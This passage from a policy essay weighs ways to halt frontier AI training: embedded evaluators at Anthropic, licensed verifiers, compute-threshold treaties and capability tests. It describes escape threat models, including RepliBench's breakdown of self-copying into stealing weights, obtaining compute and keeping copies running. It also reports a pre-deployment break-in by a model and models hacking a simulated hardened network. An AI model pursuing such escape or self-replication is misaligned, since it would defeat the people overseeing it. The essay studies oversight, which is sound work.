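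Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also intend to set up a standards body by early 2027 to write common rules for the industry, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has separately proposed shared limits on how capable models may become, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Common rules would reduce developers' fear of being undercut by a rival, but a body run by developers would still have an interest in rules they find acceptable.

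### Evaluators inside the company

The developers' most substantial reply is to let outsiders in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI made a similar promise. The proposal is modelled on banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic reasons that a big bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so the examiners have to work inside it.

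Anthropic announced the first arrangement a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only some kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified. Other evaluators get weaker terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

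Permission to publish had long been contentious. Until then, METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on terms that gave the company much more power. Anthropic could have blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

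From mid-August to late October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

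The finding bears directly on Anthropic's threshold. The company's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version that the true figure might plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

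Anthropic had changed the wording of the threshold a week before the date of those models. Version 3.4 of its policy clarified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was no faster than before. That is a sensible reading of a rule intended to catch runaway acceleration. But with a measured value of 1.97 and a limit of 2, whoever defines the threshold largely determines whether it has been crossed.

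Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He pointed out that this project began before the embedding arrangement and is separate from it. The heavy redactions are therefore a poor guide to how the new terms will work, but they do show that a developer can have a respectable safety reason to withhold the evidence outsiders would need.

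On balance, the episode favours outside evaluators. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring account. But METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes this complaint about embedding, and also objects that there are too few staff and too little independence. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donations fund METR and that it takes no fee for its evaluations, but that the companies give it free use of their models. The security specialist Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they would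 spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, another specialist quoted there, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

More staff would solve Krell's problem. A harder problem is that Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can presumably end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

### The case for licensed verifiers

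Bills from several American states and members of Congress would create a legal basis for outside checks on AI systems. They use the term independent verification organization (IVO) for a licensed, expert body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. An IVO could be a large firm, a small non-profit or a single consultant. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a system would have to work.

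One attraction of private verifiers is that they can specialise. No single body is likely to be good at everything from computer security to detecting deception. Licences could cover particular kinds of work, so a verifier approved to test AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to assess hacking. Private organisations can also pay more than governments, which often cap salaries.

Private verifiers would also face competition. A public institute that does poor work may carry on for years because nobody else has the job. A licensing body could compare several verifiers, give more work to the better ones and drop the worst. Because private verifiers are somewhat independent of government, a change of administration would also be less likely to alter what they test for, provided the licensing body had some protection from politics too.

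There are good reasons to doubt each of these advantages. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues worry that people who share friends, employers and ideas about AI risk will also share blind spots. Competition can improve verifiers, but it can also make them more lenient if their customer is the company under review. Distance from government is less valuable if the verifier is close to the industry.

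### What the laws would require

The four main American measures have similar vocabulary but place very different duties on developers.

| Measure | Status | Must developers use a verifier? | Who approves the verifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, this is a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, which can approve up to five |
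| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers need a yearly audit from 2028 | Not specified, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers need an assessment every six months | The US Commerce Department |

California has created a voluntary licence. In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to volunteer but also to hope for a lenient verifier. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. Its audits, like the assessments in the federal bill, concern catastrophic risks, which would include loss of control.

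The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest to a compromise with supporters of public institutes, because government would write much of the test and private specialists would carry it out. The Commerce Department would license the private verifiers, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) would develop evaluation frameworks and standards.

None of these arrangements is well suited to deciding whether to halt a training run. Kalkar and colleagues' comparison lists no power to stop training in any of the four measures. The audits are also too infrequent. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a model about every two months, so roughly six could appear between Illinois audits and three between federal assessments. Audits that far apart can check whether a company has a sound procedure for halting training and follows it, but not whether a run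 in progress should stop.

### Who picks the verifier, and who pays

AI companies usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat also suggests that evaluators are less reliable when the companies they assess choose and pay them.

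They propose making the companies pay for verification without letting them choose their verifiers. A law would require developers to pay fees in advance into a common fund, with higher fees for models that needed more work. A licensing body would decide which verifiers were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would run the fund and assign the work.

For each assessment, verifiers would submit a plan setting out the question, the methods and the evidence they needed. An independent committee would rule out those without the necessary skill or security, and only then compare prices. The company could object to the chosen verifier over a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the verifier for finishing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a pass or for finding more faults.

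Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto. If a company withheld information, the verifier could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would be especially useful in a dispute over loss of control, because a developer could not pass by withholding its most worrying results.

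Other industries already use parts of this design. American law requires public companies to pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and they face legal action if they don't. Voluntary versions are weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The trust employs the board's members, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

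Drug companies also pay fees, which help fund the Food and Drug Administration, a public regulator that reviews their trial results and decides whether a drug is safe. A compulsory fund could therefore pay for a public institute just as well as for private verifiers. It would stop companies from buying a favourable judgement, but it does not settle who should judge.

The bigger obstacle is that most of these bodies don't exist. Before the first assessment under the new rules, someone would have to create the licensing body, the fund administrator and the organisations that certify individual evaluators, and give them all legal powers. The design is also aimed mainly at AI systems in use, such as a tutor in a school or a tool for screening job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues think that current plans focus too much on catastrophic risks from a few leading companies. They want findings to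 apply to a particular version of a system in a particular setting, which is difficult when a model is still being trained and changes every day.

They also do not want private verifiers to make the final decision. They describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and would let lawmakers decide which risks justify intervention. Under their design, a verifier could report that a model had copied itself to an outside server, but a regulator or a court would decide what the developer must do in response.

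## The case against making a halt depend on any evaluator's verdict

Two groups of critics who agree on little else don't want a halt to depend on anyone's verdict, whether it comes from an institute, a developer or a private verifier. One group wants governments to limit training before there is a dangerous system to examine. The other doubts that an evaluator could measure how close a system is to loss of control, and would rather regulate how people use AI and prepare society for accidents and attacks.

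### Why a verdict could come too late

The case for limits fixed in advance comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to do so.

He argues that restricting training is much easier than containing a trained model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and a government can find a building that holds that many. Once trained, the model can run on a handful of them. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. To contain a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even the small groups of chips that could run it.

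Deleting the model wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves more copies along the way. The developer could keep one, or a thief could take one before anyone started looking. Even a developer that deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival government. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists some partial remedies, such as models that run only on particular hardware. Stolen weights would then be hard to use, but the developer could still run the model.

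This is a difficulty for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which relies on tests during development. Suppose a model passes its test in March and fails in June. A pause stops it from becoming more capable, but the June version and its saved copies already exist. Supporters of the treaty could answer that institutes should set the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a model fails the test before it becomes dangerous.

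That would work if the institutes knew roughly how big the margin had to be. Barnett thinks nobody does, because nobody can predict what abilities a training run will produce, or measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Governments might recognise a point of no return only after passing it.

Barnett would also start restraining AI earlier than most people might expect. He counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help to build one that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that speeds up AI research could weaken any limit based on the size of training runs, because it could discover more efficient training methods just by running. It would also make controls on human researchers much less useful, because the research would depend less on them. Such a model may look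 harmless, since all it does is write code and run experiments.

This definition creates a difficulty for his plan. Barnett would let people go on using existing models because he doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If such models substantially help to build dangerous ones, governments would have to monitor how companies run existing models as well as limit training. Deciding whether the models help that much requires the kind of judgement about capability that fixed limits are supposed to avoid.

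### How the compute limits would work

Barnett's plan builds on a draft treaty he helped write. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two compute thresholds, which divide training runs into three classes.

| Total computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
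| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The authorities must approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |

An official applying these rules wouldn't need to know what a model can do. Computation is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and running time, and an inspector can check it while the chips are running.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as it allows, and the EU's presumption of systemic risk starts at ten times as much. Companies would have to stop training new leading models as soon as the agreement took effect. They could keep running existing models and building specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to make a model dangerous, and they think setting the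 limit too high would do enormous harm.

To prevent secret training, the agreement would require anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows how this rule supports the limit on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision often used for training. If 16 of them ran at half that speed, the time they would need to reach the illegal level is:

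10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

That is about four years. The same chips would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, so the authorities would find it much harder to catch unapproved runs in the middle class.

A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement and could change the thresholds. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.

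Someone would have to judge whether those conditions held, so MIRI's plan still needs expert verdicts. But while the experts were unsure, companies would stay stopped, and they could resume training only once there was good evidence of safety. The conditional treaty, at least on one reading, would let them carry on training until an institute found an unacceptable risk.

Scher and colleagues admit that the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would probably find it absurd to accept them.

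### Would a fixed limit go out of date?

The main objection to a compute limit is that developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a limit that blocks dangerous models this year may allow them in a few years.

People who make this objection can cite an estimate by Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, they calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

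But this is the cost of running a model, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes clear, whereas a compute threshold limits training. Running costs also depend on chip prices and the seller's profit margin. The decline also slows over time. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Epoch AI found that costs fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached a given level, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would mean 75-fold and 5-fold drops.

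For training, Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a model takes C operations to train today, the limit is L, and the requirement falls r-fold each year, then the number of years until someone can legally train an equally capable model is:

t = log(C ÷ L) ÷ log(r)

Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations, 100 times MIRI's limit. The limit would block it for about four years if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, but for just over one year if it falls 60-fold a year. A fixed limit would therefore delay such a model, but estimates of the rate differ too much to tell for how long.

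The rule about small groups of chips would weaken in the same way. After three years of 3-fold annual improvement, 16 chips could do what takes 432 today (16 × 3 × 3 × 3). To keep the same protection, the authorities would have to cut the allowance from 16 chips to less than one. The rule would then cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

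There are other ways around the limit. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that people may become able to train models across a network of scattered computers, leaving no obvious place for a government to intervene. Barnett's suggested responses include capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A limit on training also doesn't stop developers from getting better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer.

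MIRI replies that governments would have to restrict research as well as training. The draft agreement would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used approved methods.

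This answers the objection if it works, but it makes the proposal much more intrusive than a cap on computation sounds. Officials would have to decide which research was too dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they aren't excited about restricting research.

The council could also lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. An earlier plan, *Taking control* (2023), gave this task to an international body called MAGIC. Such a body would also need evaluators, to find out what models trained just under the limit could do. But their job would be easier than the one the conditional treaty gives the institutes, because they could review a general limit from time to time and leave plenty of room for error, and no company would be waiting for them to rule on its partly trained model.

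Epoch AI's work also supports MIRI's case for acting before anyone trains a model with a dangerous ability. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that can run on a consumer GPU a year or less behind the leading models. If an institute discovered a dangerous ability in a new model, and other developers kept training and publishing theirs, people might be able to run something similar at home about a year later.

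### Is closeness the right thing to measure?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject both the institutes' verdict and MIRI's limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predict that AI will change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. They don't think people need drastic policies or technical breakthroughs to stay in control of it.

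Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task. Power is its ability to change the world around it, and people decide how much power to allow by choosing what the system can access and who checks its work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that power has to increase with them. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), they therefore reject the idea that AI development has a critical point beyond which humanity can't remain in control.

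If they are right, testing a model in a laboratory can't show how close it is to loss of control, just as testing an engine can't show how likely the driver is to crash. This is a strong objection to any halt based on the model's abilities alone, but a weaker one if the judge also examines the system's safeguards and access, as an institute could with enough cooperation from the developer.

They also object to limits stated as a probability, such as Barten's 0.002% a year, because they think nobody can estimate the risk. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their answers often differ by orders of magnitude.

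Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. Until there is better evidence about AI, they don't want the state to restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

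MIRI's researchers also think nobody can measure how close the danger is, yet they conclude that companies should stop. Better tests would help both sides. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor want a government to justify its restrictions, whereas MIRI wants developers to wait until someone can justify going ahead.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems to earn people's trust gradually. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. They treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with the help of other AI systems. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, dispute this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue, among other things, that controlling AI systems isn't enough if the systems aren't aligned.

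The Hugging Face incident is a problem for sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. They argue that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, but this break-in happened before any customer had decided to trust the model. But OpenAI responded much as engineers normally do after a failure. The incident shows that dangerous behaviour can begin before deployment, but not that ordinary methods of control are bound to fail.

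### Resilience and rules on use

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to restricting AI development is resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and software companies could pay people who find security flaws. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to look for their own weaknesses. Organisations that use AI systems could limit the damage those systems do by giving them only the access they need and installing automatic cut-offs. Regulators could set different rules for different industries.

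Most of these measures would be useful even if loss of control never came close, but they are slow and need many organisations to cooperate. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government hasn't been good at this kind of work. Scher and colleagues object that attackers may get dangerous AI before defenders are ready, and that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may always be too hard to defend against.

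Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on who can build powerful AI would make things worse. If everyone had to rely on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone who relied on them, much as computer worms once spread through machines running Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access needed for safety research. Restrictions could also keep useful tools from the people who defend computer networks.

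Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that such restrictions would last. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In their 2026 essay, they argue that AI has no equivalent, that foreign rivals can catch up within months, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat the controls. MIRI replies that chips are the equivalent, since almost all of them come from a small number of factories. That is a fair reply for now, but it gets weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

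According to the same essay, "extraordinary" government interventions need an especially good justification. An intervention is extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harm that people expect but haven't seen, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly discuss misuse, and a halt to prevent loss of control does better on their test than the restrictions they have in mind. A halt would be a precaution, but a developer whose own model escaped would be directly responsible, unlike a company whose customer used a chatbot to plan an attack. And a treaty that national legislatures had debated and approved would not bypass democracy. An emergency order banning the release of a model would be more extraordinary by this standard.

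### What both camps still want from public institutes

Barnett wants governments to track what AI systems can do, especially how well they can automate AI research. He would require developers to report their models' abilities, incidents and hardware. He also suggests outside audits, interviews with staff and permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A public institute could do much of this work. Under MIRI's agreement, it could also check medium-sized training runs and warn the council when the thresholds needed lowering. The ban on larger runs would apply whatever the institute found.

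Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning systems, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, all of which an institute could help with. They regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. But they prefer several regulators to a single one, so they probably wouldn't give an institute the final say over training. Some sceptics would go further. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the fear of an AI takeover as science fiction, yet calls for independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems.

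The two camps come closest to agreeing on AI that improves AI. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan doubts that automating individual research tasks will lead to a sudden jump in progress. He expects people to still be needed for the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and thinks this gives them enough opportunities to oversee the whole process. But he warns that people could lose control if AI systems developed their own successors in a closed loop. He considers that loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than compute or harm thresholds.

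Barnett would try to prevent anyone from building a system capable of this, while Narayanan would regulate the process itself. A model's test scores wouldn't show whether a company had fully automated its research, so someone would have to go inside and find out which decisions its researchers still made themselves.

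## Can closeness to loss of control be measured?

Institutes can test whether a model has the abilities it would need to escape human control. A model that clearly lacks one of them probably isn't close to loss of control. If a model has every ability the institutes know how to test, they can no longer rule out that it is close, but they can't say how close. The best models are approaching this point, at least in hacking, where they now solve tests that evaluators expected to stay difficult for much longer.

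### How a test for self-copying works

People would find it very hard to switch off an AI system that kept copying itself across the internet. AISI tests for this ability with a set of tasks that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues describe in *RepliBench* (2025). They started from a successful escape and worked backwards, using a version of fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace how a system could fail. They concluded that a model would have to do four things:

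- get hold of its own weights
- obtain money or computing power
- set up a working copy of itself on a new machine
- keep that copy running for a long time without people regaining control of it

They then broke these down into skills small enough to test, which produced 86 tasks in 20 families. In one task, the model has to open an account with a simulated cloud provider. In another, it has to set up a copy of itself on a second machine, and the copy has to repeat the process. The models work in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

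If self-copying requires all four skills, a model that can't keep its copies running can't yet do it, however well it scores on the other three. This is called an inability argument, and it is the main way a test of ability can support a claim that a model is safe. To make this argument, the institute doesn't need to know what the model is inclined to do or to let it try to escape.

In 2025, models failed enough tasks to support this argument. The best model in the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 task families, but only 9 in their hardest versions. The models were good at renting cloud computers, but they did badly at the identity checks that financial companies use and struggled to set up copies that would last.

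The pass mark was low. A model passed if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One that succeeded only 7% of the time would have managed that:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

A low pass mark is sensible here, because a model that can't reach it really is bad at the task.

Passing every test wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, because the tasks are simplified and the model attempts them separately. In a real escape, it would have to do them in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of getting through each of four stages, its chance of getting through all of them would be about 13% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Even a 13% chance would be worrying if the model could try more than once.

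Failure is better evidence than success, but its strength depends on the list of skills tested. AISI's *RepliBench* summary limits the conclusion to "the model we are considering", meaning AISI's analysis of what self-copying requires. If that analysis missed a route, a model could fail the test and still escape. A person could also help, for example by passing an identity check that the model can't pass itself.

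According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 task families, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. AISI still thought models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, because they remained weak at the later stages.

These results predate the models of late 2026, which are much better at long technical tasks, so they don't show that a model now in training can't copy itself.

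The average is also the wrong number for an inability argument, and a judge would want to see each model's worst scores instead. A model could average 60% by succeeding every time at six tasks out of ten and never at the other four, which would be good evidence that missing skills still limited it. Another model could have the same average because it succeeded 60% of the time at every task, and no missing skill would stop it.

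### What ten failures show

For most of the results in the Trends Report, AISI ran each task ten times per model. Ten failures out of ten may look conclusive, but a fairly capable model could produce them by bad luck. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

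(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten slightly more than one time in 20.

More attempts would lower the bound, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so an institute would need about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%. An institute could afford that many runs. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest hacking test cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

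Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a thousand attempts would produce ten successes on average.

Repeating a test also doesn't correct for weak elicitation. AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model, meaning the software that gives it tools and organises its work. The model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. Their best scaffold also needed only about 13% as much text as an unoptimised one to reach the same performance. A model that fails a test three hundred times might therefore be failing only because its scaffold is poor.

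### How much can change between tests

An institute can't test a model continuously, so it would have to call a halt some way below the dangerous level. The faster models improve, the larger that margin would have to be.

The usual measure of improvement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Evaluators measure length by how long the task would take a human expert. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If time horizons double at a steady rate, the growth between two tests is:

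growth = 2^(months between tests ÷ doubling time in months)

If tests are six months apart, ability grows by a factor of 1.7 between them when it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 2.8 when it doubles every four months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than even the faster trend predicted. For software tasks, AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR (2026) put the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at about 7 months.

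The pace may have increased again. METR's autumn study of Anthropic found capabilities improving at about twice their earlier rate, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's study used a combined index of benchmark results, which doesn't convert directly into time horizons. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two.

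Suppose an institute decided that a model became dangerous once it could complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours. This hypothetical threshold illustrates how the safety margin would have to change.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 6 months | Halt at, with tests every 6 months | Halt at, with tests every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate for hacking, November 2025 | 1.7 times | 24 hours | 34 hours |
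| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate for hacking, February 2026 | 2.4 times | 17 hours | 30 hours |
| 4 months | METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 28 hours |
| 2 months | The same figure if progress has since doubled in speed | 8 times | 5 hours | 20 hours |

On the 2025 estimate, an institute that tested every six months could let a model get more than halfway to the dangerous level before stopping it. If ability now doubles every two months, the institute would have to stop the model at an eighth of that level, and the developer could fairly complain that the model was nowhere near dangerous. Testing every two months would allow a much smaller safety margin. Frequent access during training may therefore help an institute more than a better test would.

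The margin also has to cover measurement error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a writer using the name ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which is nearly five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Evaluators seem to know how fast models are improving more precisely than how capable they are now, which is what a halt threshold depends on.

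The uncertainty is greatest for the strongest models. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR could not have said whether the model exceeded a limit of 40 hours.

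Progress isn't smooth either. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model could therefore improve sharply after passing a test, without a new training run or a new name.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what time horizon a model would need to escape human control. RepliBench tests skills more closely related to escape, but its scores can't go above 100%, so they can't keep doubling as time horizons can. Time horizons are probably more useful for deciding how soon to test a model again than for deciding when to stop training it.

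### When models outgrow the tests

A test can't show which model is closest to passing if they all fail, or how much further a model's abilities go if it always passes. AISI's set of short hacking tasks is nearly too easy to measure the limits of the best models. It contains only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

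AISI has responded by building harder tests. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The network has modern defences and, unlike AISI's earlier simulations, no planted weakness. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

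AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two models had solved the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only months earlier, failed every time. The fastest run took a little over five hours. The test had taken five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

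If models' abilities double every four months, they more than double in the five months it takes to build such a test (2^(5/4) ≈ 2.4). A test twice as hard as the best model could manage when work began would therefore be too easy by the time it was finished. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's warning that, at the current rate, models may be able to beat new simulations before the institute finishes building them.

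Breaking into a company's network at a tester's request isn't loss of control, but the ability matters because realistic security around the weights was one of the things that held models back on RepliBench in 2025. Zero Energy doesn't test that directly, and a leading developer's defences may be much stronger. Even so, an institute could no longer safely assume that the best models can't break into a hardened network.

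AISI's results support OpenAI's August warning that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, but AISI published them in December, when the model was already on the market. A halt rule that required proof of the ability, rather than a failure to rule it out, would therefore have taken effect too late. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty doesn't make clear which of the two it requires, and this may matter more than the choice of threshold.

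### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

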